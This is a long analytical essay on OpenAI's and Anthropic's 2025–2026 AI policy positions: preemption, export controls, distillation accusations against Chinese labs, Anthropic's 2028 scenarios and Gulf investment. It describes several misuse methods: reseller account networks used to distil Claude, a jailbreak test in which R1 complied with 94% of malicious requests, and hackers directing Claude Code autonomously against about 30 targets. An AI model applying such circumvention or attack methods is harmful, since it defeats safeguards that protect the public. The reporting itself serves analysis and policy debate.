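President Trump had ordered his officials to write an AI Action Plan, and the White House science office asked the public for proposals. Anthropic (2025) replied on 6 March and OpenAI (2025) a week later. Other technology companies also sent proposals, and Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observed that they were using DeepSeek's success to push for controversial policies.

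| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Exempt companies that cooperate with federal reviewers from state rules on frontier model security | No request |
| Copyright | Protect training on copyrighted work as fair use | No request |
| Model testing | Voluntary, with legal protection in return | Federal capacity to test any powerful model; compulsory tests if evidence shows critical risks |
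| Chips for China | Keep the controls and perhaps widen them | Keep the controls and add the H20 |
| Chips for other countries | Remove national caps and put more countries in the top tier | Review more orders and require agreements against smuggling |
| Energy | Tax credits, loans, faster permits and a law to expand power lines | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 |
| Government use of AI | Faster approval of AI tools and custom models for national security | AI help wherever federal staff process text, images, audio or video |

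OpenAI's first request was for preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law. It counted 781 AI-related bills introduced in the states that year, and argued that such laws help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. It proposed protecting companies from state rules if they volunteered to work with the federal government on testing and security. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff", Insurance Journal (2025) reported. But most of the 781 bills had little to do with frontier models. The one bill that OpenAI named, California's SB 1047 on the safety of large models, had already failed.

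On copyright, OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers could train on everything and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". It was facing numerous copyright lawsuits at the time. In this argument, OpenAI left out the possibility that American labs could keep using the material and pay for it. Senator Brian Schatz raised this at a hearing in May, telling technology executives that he could see no real tension except that they would "like to pay as little as possible".

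On exports, OpenAI proposed revising the diffusion rule, a Commerce Department regulation of January 2025 that sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced chips many of them could buy. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but open the top one to any country that committed to "democratic AI principles" and posed little risk of passing chips to China. China and its few allies would get nothing. OpenAI recommended a "commercial growth lens" and used marketing terms, calling the world minus China the "Total Addressable Market". It also warned that if the United States did not move fast, hundreds of billions of dollars waiting to be invested in AI infrastructure would go to Chinese-backed projects.

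OpenAI described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". Its main evidence was that Chinese law requires the company to hand over user data on demand. That shows that DeepSeek could not refuse the Chinese state, as Amodei also argued, but not that the state runs it. OpenAI used R1 to show that the American lead was narrow and shrinking, which made any burden on American labs look dangerous, but it did not claim that R1 was better than American models.

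Anthropic used R1 to argue for testing. In Anthropic's evaluations, R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the person asking was plainly malicious. Anthropic did not think R1 was capable enough to be a real danger, but it wanted the government to be able to test later models quickly, whoever made them. It reported that its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also become more helpful with parts of weapons development. It wrote that if evidence showed critical risks to national security, "developers like Anthropic should be required" to test for them. Anthropic was still worried about careless developers, but it now presented that worry as a matter of national security.

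Under the diffusion rule, buyers in the middle tier could order up to 1,700 Nvidia H100s, worth about $40 million, without review. Anthropic wanted a lower limit to make smuggling harder. It also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. OpenAI's position on China was similar. It suggested extending controls to chips needed for running models on a large scale and for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Nvidia's H20 fits that description. It is worse than the H100 for the first stage of training but very good at generating text, which matters for reinforcement learning.

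Anthropic tied lab security to chip export controls, because anyone who stole a frontier model would get the product of chips that China was not allowed to buy. It asked for federal security standards and for intelligence agencies to share warnings with the labs. Anthropic based its energy target on a projection that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027. It warned that without enough power at home, American developers might move to authoritarian countries that were offering them cheap energy, and it cited articles about the Middle East.

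Both companies asked for things that would make them money. Both needed electricity, and OpenAI was already a partner in Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres. Both also wanted the government as a customer. Relief from state laws would have cut OpenAI's legal risk, and a favourable copyright policy could have helped it in court. Its export plan would have opened foreign markets, which it began to pursue that spring through its OpenAI for Countries programme. Chip controls helped Anthropic too, by holding back Chinese competitors and leaving more chips for American buyers, while Nvidia lost sales.

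Someone who feared China but owned no AI company would have had good reason to ask for chip controls, lab security and government testing. They might have supported new power plants too, but would have needed much more persuading about copyright and state safety rules. Compulsory tests and security standards would have burdened Anthropic, although less than a competitor that had not started on them. OpenAI accepted some limits on where it could sell, but asked for little that would have constrained how it built models.

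### Altman returns to the Senate

On 8 May 2025, two years after asking senators to license powerful AI, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for America to copy Europe and create a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process". "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, according to the committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025). He said that if rules held American labs back, people would use a better product made by somebody else.

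Cruz's wording invited that answer, but a licence is a form of prior approval, so Altman had reversed his main request from 2023. He still told Schatz that self-regulation was not enough, though he added that he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he learned "more about how the world works". He agreed that regulation should depend on risk. The other three witnesses said that the country needed its standards agency, NIST, to set AI standards, whereas Altman thought this could be helpful but was not necessary. He told Senator Cynthia Lummis that complying with 50 different sets of state rules would be "quite bad" and that he wanted one "light touch" federal framework.

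In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) said OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. He wrote that AGI would not fulfil its potential unless it was safe, and pointed to OpenAI's own testing and openness. He was therefore asking for less outside control than in 2023, while expecting AGI within a few years.

Fortune (2025) noted that the 2025 hearing was all about geopolitics, while the 2023 hearing had been about safety. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. Altman's change of position can also be defended on the merits, since he told Cruz that America's lead over China was "not a huge amount of time", and slow approvals matter more when the lead is short. But in 2023 he had proposed answering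 foreign competition with global standards backed by American control of chips. He did not repeat the proposal in 2025, although America still had the best chips.

### Would regulation cost the United States its lead?

In late 2025, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten tried to quantify this in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He looked at the bills safety advocates then backed, mainly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results to the government.

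His estimate runs as follows:

1. Two nonprofits that test AI models, METR and Apollo Research, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company might pay $25 million for similar work.
2. Training OpenAI's next major model might cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add about a thousandth.
3. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% of training costs in all.
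4. The next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%.

Alexander put America's advantage in total compute at about ten to one. A 2% increase in costs would reduce it to about 9.8 to one. He treated a tenfold advantage as worth one to two years, so if progress is steady, the increase would shorten America's lead by three to six days.

He compared this with chip sales. Citing projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, he wrote that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and about ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Allowing Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China could cut the advantage to about two to one. He also thought some safety rules might help America, since measures that keep a dangerous model from escaping also keep spies from stealing it.

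The calculation assumes that compute decides who has the best models and that China will not catch up in chips until about 2035. It covers only rules for AI developers. Alexander thought that Colorado's AI Act, which regulates schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions, could do real damage, because China hopes to win by adopting AI faster. His figure also does not apply to rules that make a lab wait. If the government took three months to license each new model, as it might have under Altman's 2023 proposal, the delay could set labs back by far more than six days.

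The best reply is *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* from Strange Loop Canon, which accepts most of Alexander's points but rejects his conclusion. Its main objection is that the direct cost of compliance understates how much it slows an organisation. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees (2.5%) work in its legal department, but the essay argues that the department strains the business far more than that share suggests. Rules also tend to grow over time. If AI starts to improve itself and the race is close, every month could matter, and China's present lack of interest in superintelligence could end quickly.

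The objection about friction is reasonable, but the Facebook example does not measure it, and Alexander had already multiplied the direct cost by ten to allow for delay and complexity. He also considers being wrong by another factor of ten, with ten such rules in place. Costs would then rise about 2.6-fold and the compute advantage would fall to roughly four to one, a serious loss but smaller than the one he expected from selling China advanced chips. The reply acknowledges that most current proposals do not yet have the effect it describes. The argument about China is therefore weak against rules on testing and disclosure, and stronger against long approvals or a pause that binds only American labs.

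OpenAI had asked for protection specifically from state rules on frontier model security, where Alexander found the costs to be small. SB 1047 also raised questions of legal liability, which his estimate does not cover, so OpenAI could argue that it faced a heavier burden. Even so, its argument about China was stronger against laws like Colorado's than against frontier security rules. Anthropic's main request, for tighter chip controls, concerned what Alexander considered the most important influence on the balance with China.

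### What became policy

Trump's administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Anthropic wrote that many of the recommendations reflected its submission, and praised the plan's support for faster permits, federal use of AI, safety testing and security. It still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards. In October, OpenAI (2025) also welcomed the plan and a move by the Department of Energy to speed up energy projects. The government had readily taken up both labs' requests on energy and federal adoption of AI, from which both stood to earn money.

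The labs had less success on exports. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), published on 30 April, urged the government to keep and strengthen the diffusion rule. Eight days later, Cruz told the Commerce Committee that Trump planned to rescind it. Doing so would remove the caps OpenAI disliked, but also the tiers both labs had wanted to keep. Late in the year, Alexander wrote that the administration kept proposing to allow direct sales of advanced chips to China. Washington had accepted that it was in a race with China but had not adopted Anthropic's main proposal for winning it.

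Preemption advanced further when Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" for AI in November 2025 and signed an executive order in December aimed at a "minimally burdensome" national policy, according to WLF (2026), a legal foundation that favours free markets. But a president cannot simply cancel state laws. National Law Review pointed out that OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its March submission that preemption "will require an act of Congress". In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of such an act, the Great American AI Act. WLF thought that passing one would require a compromise between the parties.

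OpenAI supports federal preemption of state AI laws. In March 2025 it proposed preemption as a reward for companies that cooperated with federal reviewers. A year later its policy newsletter argued more generally for national standards over state regulation, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also backs Leading the Future, a political fund that has raised more than $100 million. The fund launched a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy that would override state laws, according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*.

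Anthropic did not ask for preemption in its submission. It wanted labs to agree on a common standard for disclosing how they test and secure their models, and it has since advocated for transparency laws. Preemption could override the transparency laws that California and New York have passed. Anthropic could consistently support a single federal law at least as demanding as the state laws it replaces, but not preemption that puts nothing in their place.

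## Anthropic's measures against Chinese firms and its 2028 paper

In March 2025 Anthropic asked the US government to keep American chips away from Chinese developers. That September it began refusing Chinese-owned customers. Over the next year it accused three Chinese labs of copying its models, and it stayed out of an industry campaign for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. It explained its reasons most fully in a May 2026 paper about what the world might look like in 2028.

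### The ownership ban

Anthropic already barred customers in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, RTÉ reported. But Chinese companies could still use Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. On 4 September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from a barred country.

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives the reasons. Companies under the control of "adversarial nations like China" may have to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees want. It says they could use Claude to build tools for the Chinese military, to improve their own models through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), or to compete with technology companies in the United States and allied countries. The last reason is at least partly commercial. The rule is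 also based only on ownership, so a Chinese-owned game studio loses access along with a supplier to the army.

An Anthropic executive estimated the lost revenue at "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who had worked in China for 15 years, told AFP that the immediate effect might be modest because American AI providers already faced barriers there and many Chinese groups preferred local products, TRT World reported. The revenue figure is Anthropic's own estimate, but giving up sales is still better evidence of sincerity than asking for a law whose costs fall on others.

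Hughes (2025) noted in *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* that Anthropic expected some of the lost business to go to its rivals. This made the policy more costly for Anthropic but less useful against China, since a Chinese-owned firm could buy from another American lab. Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause alone, in February 2026, because careless competitors would carry on. It accepted the same problem when it stopped these sales, perhaps because losing the customers cost it money but did not threaten its place at the frontier.

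### The case Anthropic made to the Senate

Three months after the ban, Anthropic asked Congress to consider extending it to the whole sector. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security, told a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee on 2 December that Anthropic had put national security "ahead of our near-term profit interest". Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, thought compute was the only resource for frontier AI that China seriously lacked. China had plenty of engineers, and in 2024 it had added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States. But the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's, and manufacturers produced perhaps a hundred times as many of them. He asked senators to resist sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H20 that Anthropic had wanted to ban in March,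 and to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and on renting chips remotely.

Chhabra called this a contest "between systems of government, not peoples". He also told the senators that the Chinese Communist Party sought "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies rather than coexistence with the United States. If he was right, the Party was unlikely to be a good partner for the safety cooperation that Anthropic, five months later, said it wanted.

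His most concrete evidence was an attack that Anthropic had detected in September. Hackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 companies and government agencies, and Anthropic believed with high confidence that they worked for the Chinese state. The AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in only for the main decisions. The attack supports the fear that China's government will misuse AI. But the hackers used an American model, so building a capability first does not keep it from a hostile state if the lab sells access online. Anthropic would have needed better checks on its customers to prevent the attack, however far ahead of China it was.

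Chhabra also proposed voluntary standards for "trusted AI", under which developers would test models before release and publish the results. Most leading American labs already did this and Chinese labs generally did not. He expected allied countries to prefer American models as a "natural outcome", so the standards would have promoted American exports as well as safety.

### The distillation accusations

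On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract Claude's abilities. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Labs often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but Anthropic objected that competitors had distilled Claude without permission and from a country where it did not sell Claude.

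The labs bought access from resellers who spread requests over many accounts and could replace any that Anthropic closed. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time. The labs then sent huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at particular skills. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which is useful for training a model to reason. It also had Claude grade answers so that it could use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. In other prompts, it asked for harmless replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted these replies to teach its models to avoid censored topics.

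MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three, for about 150,000, or 1% of the total. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic identified the labs from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders can't verify much of this, but Just Security reported that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House committee that month. None of the three labs had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

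The labs used Claude a great deal, but the counts don't measure how much this improved their models. Anthropic concluded that the labs' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. This is plausible for MiniMax. It is less plausible that 150,000 exchanges explain much of DeepSeek's progress, though they could have helped with a narrow skill.

Anthropic used the accusation to defend export controls. It argued that Chinese progress did not prove that the controls had failed, because the labs had got around them by copying, and that copying on this scale needs chips too. This case for controls is hard to refute, because Anthropic can credit the controls if Chinese labs fall behind and blame evasion if they keep up. One test would be to stop the copying and smuggling and see whether the gap widens as much as Anthropic expects.

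Anthropic also warned that distilled models were unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. This worry about carelessness would apply equally to an American company that copied a model without its safeguards.

Fortune (2026) covered the dispute over how to distinguish such copying from standard industry practice. Critics also considered Anthropic poorly placed to accuse others because it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Chinese commentators called this "the thief crying thief", ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reported. The hypocrisy charge weakens Anthropic's moral claim to its outputs, but it does not affect whether the labs opened fraudulent accounts or what a distilled model could do.

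### The open-weight letter

In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distillation. On 24 July dozens of technology companies published a letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia signed it, and Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined.

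Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models make AI cheaper and let customers control their own data. It adds that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in open models, and that network defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. The letter also warns against leaving advanced AI to a few providers, much as OpenAI's founders did in 2015. Signing it did not oblige any company to release its best models. It also did not stop OpenAI from complaining about DeepSeek, because the letter defends distillation as a common technique but accepts "targeted" legal action against unlawful copying.

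Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. In a reply Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and that open models without dangerous abilities were a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition but would not stop China's army from using a model trained in secret.

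His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or deep repression. He wanted tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation mainly for this reason. His secondary fear was that people would misuse powerful models, or that the models would have serious alignment problems, wherever they came from. To address this, he wanted compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

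Amodei agreed with much of the letter but doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense would take years even in the best case. He thought testing should settle such questions before release.

Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) noted that Amodei published only after people had pressed Anthropic to take a position. Even so, his opposition to a ban is evidence that Anthropic's China policy is not simply protectionism, because a ban would have removed cheap competitors from its largest market. The measures he did support would also hold those competitors back, but less directly.

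### The two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic published its longest argument about China, "2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership", on 14 May, ten weeks before the letter. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* pointed out that President Trump was visiting China at the time and Congress was debating export controls.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) began with chips, citing an analysis that found Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, would produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Yet Anthropic said American models were ahead by "at least several months". It credited Chinese labs with talented researchers, but said they had stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. American prosecutors had charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to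 China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia, which export law did not prevent because it covers selling chips but not using them remotely.

Anthropic thought the United States and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they closed these routes. The paper does not derive this figure, but it cites a study suggesting that stricter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China. Scott Alexander had treated a tenfold advantage as worth one to two years, so the estimate is reasonable if compute determines who has the best models.

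| In 2028 | If America acts | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Smuggling and foreign rentals become much harder | Chinese labs keep their access, and Washington loosens its controls |
| Best models | American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling away | Chinese models are a few months behind |
| Security | Defenders use better AI to close off attacks | Chinese hackers gain access to more critical infrastructure |
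| World market | Most countries run on American AI | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
| Rules for AI | Democracies set them | Authoritarian governments shape them |

Anthropic warned that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a contest that ends when one side wins, though it used the word elsewhere in the paper. It expected the contest to continue, but thought 2026 might be the best chance to pull ahead because AI was starting to help build its successors. A country with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods, then use its improved models to find still better methods.

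The paper's best example of why a lead matters comes from computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview, which could find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argued that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws. Even a lead of a few months would help, and the argument does not depend on world domination or a permanent advantage.

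Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls with more money for enforcement, a law making clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and government support for exporting American AI. It did not promise to use a 24-month lead to slow down, and its Responsible Scaling Policy would not require it to. The policy's main promise to delay applies only when no competitor will soon have a comparable model, whereas Anthropic's preferred scenario has several American labs at the frontier together.

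### Careless labs in an authoritarian state

The 2028 paper combines Anthropic's two older fears in one rival, because it describes China's government as repressive and its labs as careless.

Most of the evidence about the Chinese labs comes from outside Anthropic. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, used a common jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused dangerous weapons questions far less often than American frontier models did. Users can also remove the safeguards from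 any model released with open weights.

The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Nathan Goes to China* accepts that Chinese safeguards are weaker than the best American ones, but argues that OpenAI and Anthropic raise the American average almost by themselves. If so, the figures reflect those two companies more than they reflect democracies, and a less careful American lab might deserve some of the same criticism.

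Anthropic would presumably want to deny chips even to a Chinese lab that tested its models as carefully as Anthropic does, because the Chinese government would still control that lab.

Anthropic connected the two by arguing that a close race would press companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly, and would make governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic's own conduct supports this, since three months earlier it had cited competition when it dropped its promise to pause. But a long lead over China would mainly remove one argument against American regulation, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be under the same pressure from one another.

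The paper also claims that safety talks with China have the best prospects when the United States has "a large capabilities advantage". Anthropic reasons that a leader has more influence over what others do. But the paper gives no example of a country that became more cooperative after falling behind, and a trailing country may instead refuse limits that would preserve its disadvantage, or treat safety talks as another way to hold it back. In July Amodei offered a better reason for hope, one that does not depend on an American lead. He said China might help prevent AI-made biological weapons because it too would suffer from them.

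### Jeffrey Ding's objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies Chinese AI, compared Anthropic's paper to religious dogma. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI, he first questioned the paper's urgency. Amodei had predicted in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and now the date seemed to be 2028. Ding wrote that he had been hearing since 2017 that AGI was two years away. The prediction changed less than he suggests, because Anthropic expected the technology to arrive by 2028, which is compatible with the earlier dates. His stronger point is that Anthropic builds its policy around a short window and does not consider what would follow if that timing is wrong.

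Ding objected mainly to Anthropic's view of diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or an army. Anthropic wrote that a government could put a new military AI capability into the field "in weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, including electricity, and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a lead of one or two years matters less, and the drawbacks of export controls become more important because China has time to build its own chip industry and escape future controls. Ding also denied that China would overtake the United States in using AI if the two countries' models were equally good. Chinese businesses, for example, had adopted cloud computing at half the American rate.

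A reader commented on the newsletter that Ding had not taken seriously the prospect of AI improving itself very quickly. Unlike electric motors, which could not redesign the factories that installed them, AI might help organisations adapt, and a large enough jump in ability could matter before most of the economy had changed. Ding had raised the possibility himself. He pointed to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's sloppy work, and they had to reorganise their jobs around supervising it. Ding thought a whole economy or army would find such changes much harder. But one day a week of cleanup is little work when AI writes all the code, so the experiment also gives the reader's argument some support.

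How fast AI spreads probably depends on what it is used for. Factories and armies must replace equipment and retrain people, so Ding's historical cases are a good guide there. Hackers need little more than access to a model, and the attacks with Claude Code and the repairs to Firefox both came quickly. Anthropic's case for a lead is therefore stronger for computer security than for the overall military balance.

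Ding also rejected the choice between two futures, as critics had rejected a similar choice from Altman in 2024. He considered it "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world, and compared that reasoning to the old belief that the internet would spread democracy. He did not think countries would divide neatly into users of American and Chinese AI, since the American company Perplexity already offered its customers a Chinese model. Anthropic described its scenarios as hypothetical illustrations, but its policy advice depends on them being the main possibilities. Anthropic left out a future in which tighter controls push China into making good chips, and one in which the United States gets its two-year lead but American labs use that lead carelessly.

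On safety, Ding cited a formal model by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competing teams raises the danger under some conditions and lowers it under others. The model is only indirect evidence, because the number of teams is not the same as the size of the leader's lead. His stronger objection was that chip controls make cooperation harder, particularly if countries one day want to use chips to verify each other's compliance with an agreement. He granted that the controls might be justified despite this drawback, but thought Anthropic should have admitted it.

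### Reactions among Chinese researchers

Soon after the ownership ban, Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher at Anthropic, left for Google DeepMind. Yao wrote on a personal blog that disagreement with Anthropic's anti-China statements accounted for about 40% of the decision. One departure does not show a trend, but it is an example of how the company's language can help drive researchers away. Chhabra told the Senate that the United States benefits enormously from attracting foreign talent, including many Chinese nationals. Some of them may not want to work for a company that calls their country an adversary.

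Many commentators in China looked for a commercial motive. According to ChinaTalk, the business site 36Kr called the distillation post a lobbying document, timed to help Anthropic in a contract dispute with the Pentagon. Another column argued that Anthropic had made the best possible advertisement for open models by revealing that it could trace Claude accounts to individual researchers. A company that runs an open model on its own computers does not expose its work to the model's developer in this way.

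Anthropic gains when Chinese competitors have fewer chips and cannot copy Claude, but commercial interest does not explain well why the company gave up revenue or why Amodei opposes banning Chinese models. A column in the Chinese outlet Guancha was more sympathetic, saying that Amodei fears unconstrained powerful AI in anyone's hands and "draws red lines in both directions". That reading fits his criticism of Washington, but it understates how often Anthropic's argument relies on China's form of government.

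In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) describes explaining Amodei's views to a Chinese attendee at an AI conference in Seoul. The attendee could hardly believe that Amodei's case for export controls rested only on a commitment to democracy and an expectation of very powerful AI. Zhang thinks Chinese political analysts often look for a coordinated plot and miss how sincerely some Americans hold these beliefs. Chinese technologists, who had thought they shared a project with their American counterparts, were reacting with increasing anger.

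In mid-September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on his blog that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI or AGI. "To put it dramatically", he added, this would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, but reports that readers were overwhelmingly supportive and that several prominent Chinese outlets covered the post sympathetically. The post drew more than 100,000 views in two days, according to *中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격"* (Park, 2026). The next day Liu wrote that he had not written the post to criticise Anthropic and that its views were his own.

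Liu's reasoning is close to that of the labs he distrusts. He writes kernels, the low-level code that makes AI models run efficiently on chips, and expects AI to do this as well as he does within six months to a year. He wrote that even if he slowed down or sabotaged DeepSeek's training, other companies' models would still end his career, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". American advocates of building AGI first have often compared it to the atomic bomb, with China in the place of Nazi Germany. Liu made the same comparison, but with Anthropic in Nazi Germany's place.

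He warned of a future in which a few technology companies control most resources and ordinary people have only weak AI. He proposed supplying the best AI openly and cheaply to everyone, which is close to what OpenAI promised in 2015, when the company it feared was Google. His plan depends on DeepSeek continuing to release its best work. Anthropic had observed in May that Chinese labs seemed to be starting to withhold their strongest models.

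## Gulf investors and the Pentagon dispute, 2025–2026

When OpenAI and Anthropic say that authoritarian states must not lead in AI, they mostly mean China. But their main objection, to China's form of government, also applies to the monarchies of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to build a data centre in the UAE, and Anthropic decided to seek investment from both countries. Elected governments can also abuse AI, and in February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for two purposes that the department did not want ruled out.

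### Who might seize power with AI

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei ranks the actors that he fears could use powerful AI to seize power or make their rule permanent. In order of severity, they are:

1. The Chinese Communist Party, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state.
2. Democracies with competitive AI. They need some AI-powered military tools to defend themselves, but so few people can operate these tools that a government might get around the safeguards that stop it from turning its forces on its own citizens.
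3. Other undemocratic countries with large data centres. Most cannot build frontier models, but they could seize a data centre and run someone else's.
4. AI companies, which have the models, the computing power and the expertise but lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

The entente strategy of 2024 called for democracies to gain military superiority through AI. Amodei still wanted to arm them, but he thought they should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda aimed at a country's own people. He found autonomous weapons a harder case, and The Decoder reports that his main worry was that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". In 2024, Aschenbrenner had raised the same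 worry about robotic armies.

Amodei ranked kinds of actors, so a particular Gulf monarchy could still be more dangerous than a particular democracy. But his ranking makes it harder to justify a policy just by calling one side democratic and the other authoritarian.

### OpenAI in Abu Dhabi

On 7 May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme for governments that wanted data centres and AI services built on "democratic AI rails" (OpenAI, 2025). Its first partner was the UAE, where a one-gigawatt computing cluster was planned for Abu Dhabi, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says it will expand Stargate AI infrastructure project to the UAE*. Anthropic expected that training a single frontier model would need about five times as much power by 2027. OpenAI's partners included Nvidia and the Emirati AI company G42. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes OpenAI for Countries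 as "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships".

OpenAI justified the programme by pointing to China. In a June policy paper, OpenAI (2025) wrote that America was competing with a Chinese government "advancing its autocratic version of AI". In a separate paper on security, OpenAI listed three aims: extending America's technological lead, building a broad coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI", and keeping the most advanced infrastructure in America. A monarchy can join such a coalition because "democratic" describes where the AI comes from, not how its users are governed.

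This reasoning has some force, because the Gulf states can afford to build data centres whether or not OpenAI takes part. OpenAI had warned Washington in March that investment would otherwise flow to Chinese-backed projects. An Emirati data centre full of American chips, on terms set in Washington, may be safer for the United States than one full of Chinese chips. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a forum in Malaysia that "infrastructure is destiny", Fortune (2025) reported. He also argued that the programme would help countries determine their own future in AI, but in a monarchy the ruler can determine that future without asking the people.

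OpenAI's own definition of democratic AI is harder to satisfy. Belshaw's *Authoritarian versions of AI used to consolidate power* quotes a passage from the launch announcement that gives three examples: people's freedom to choose how they work with and direct AI, a competitive free market, and "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control". To meet the last of these, OpenAI needed to show what would stop the Emirati government from using the cluster to watch its own population.

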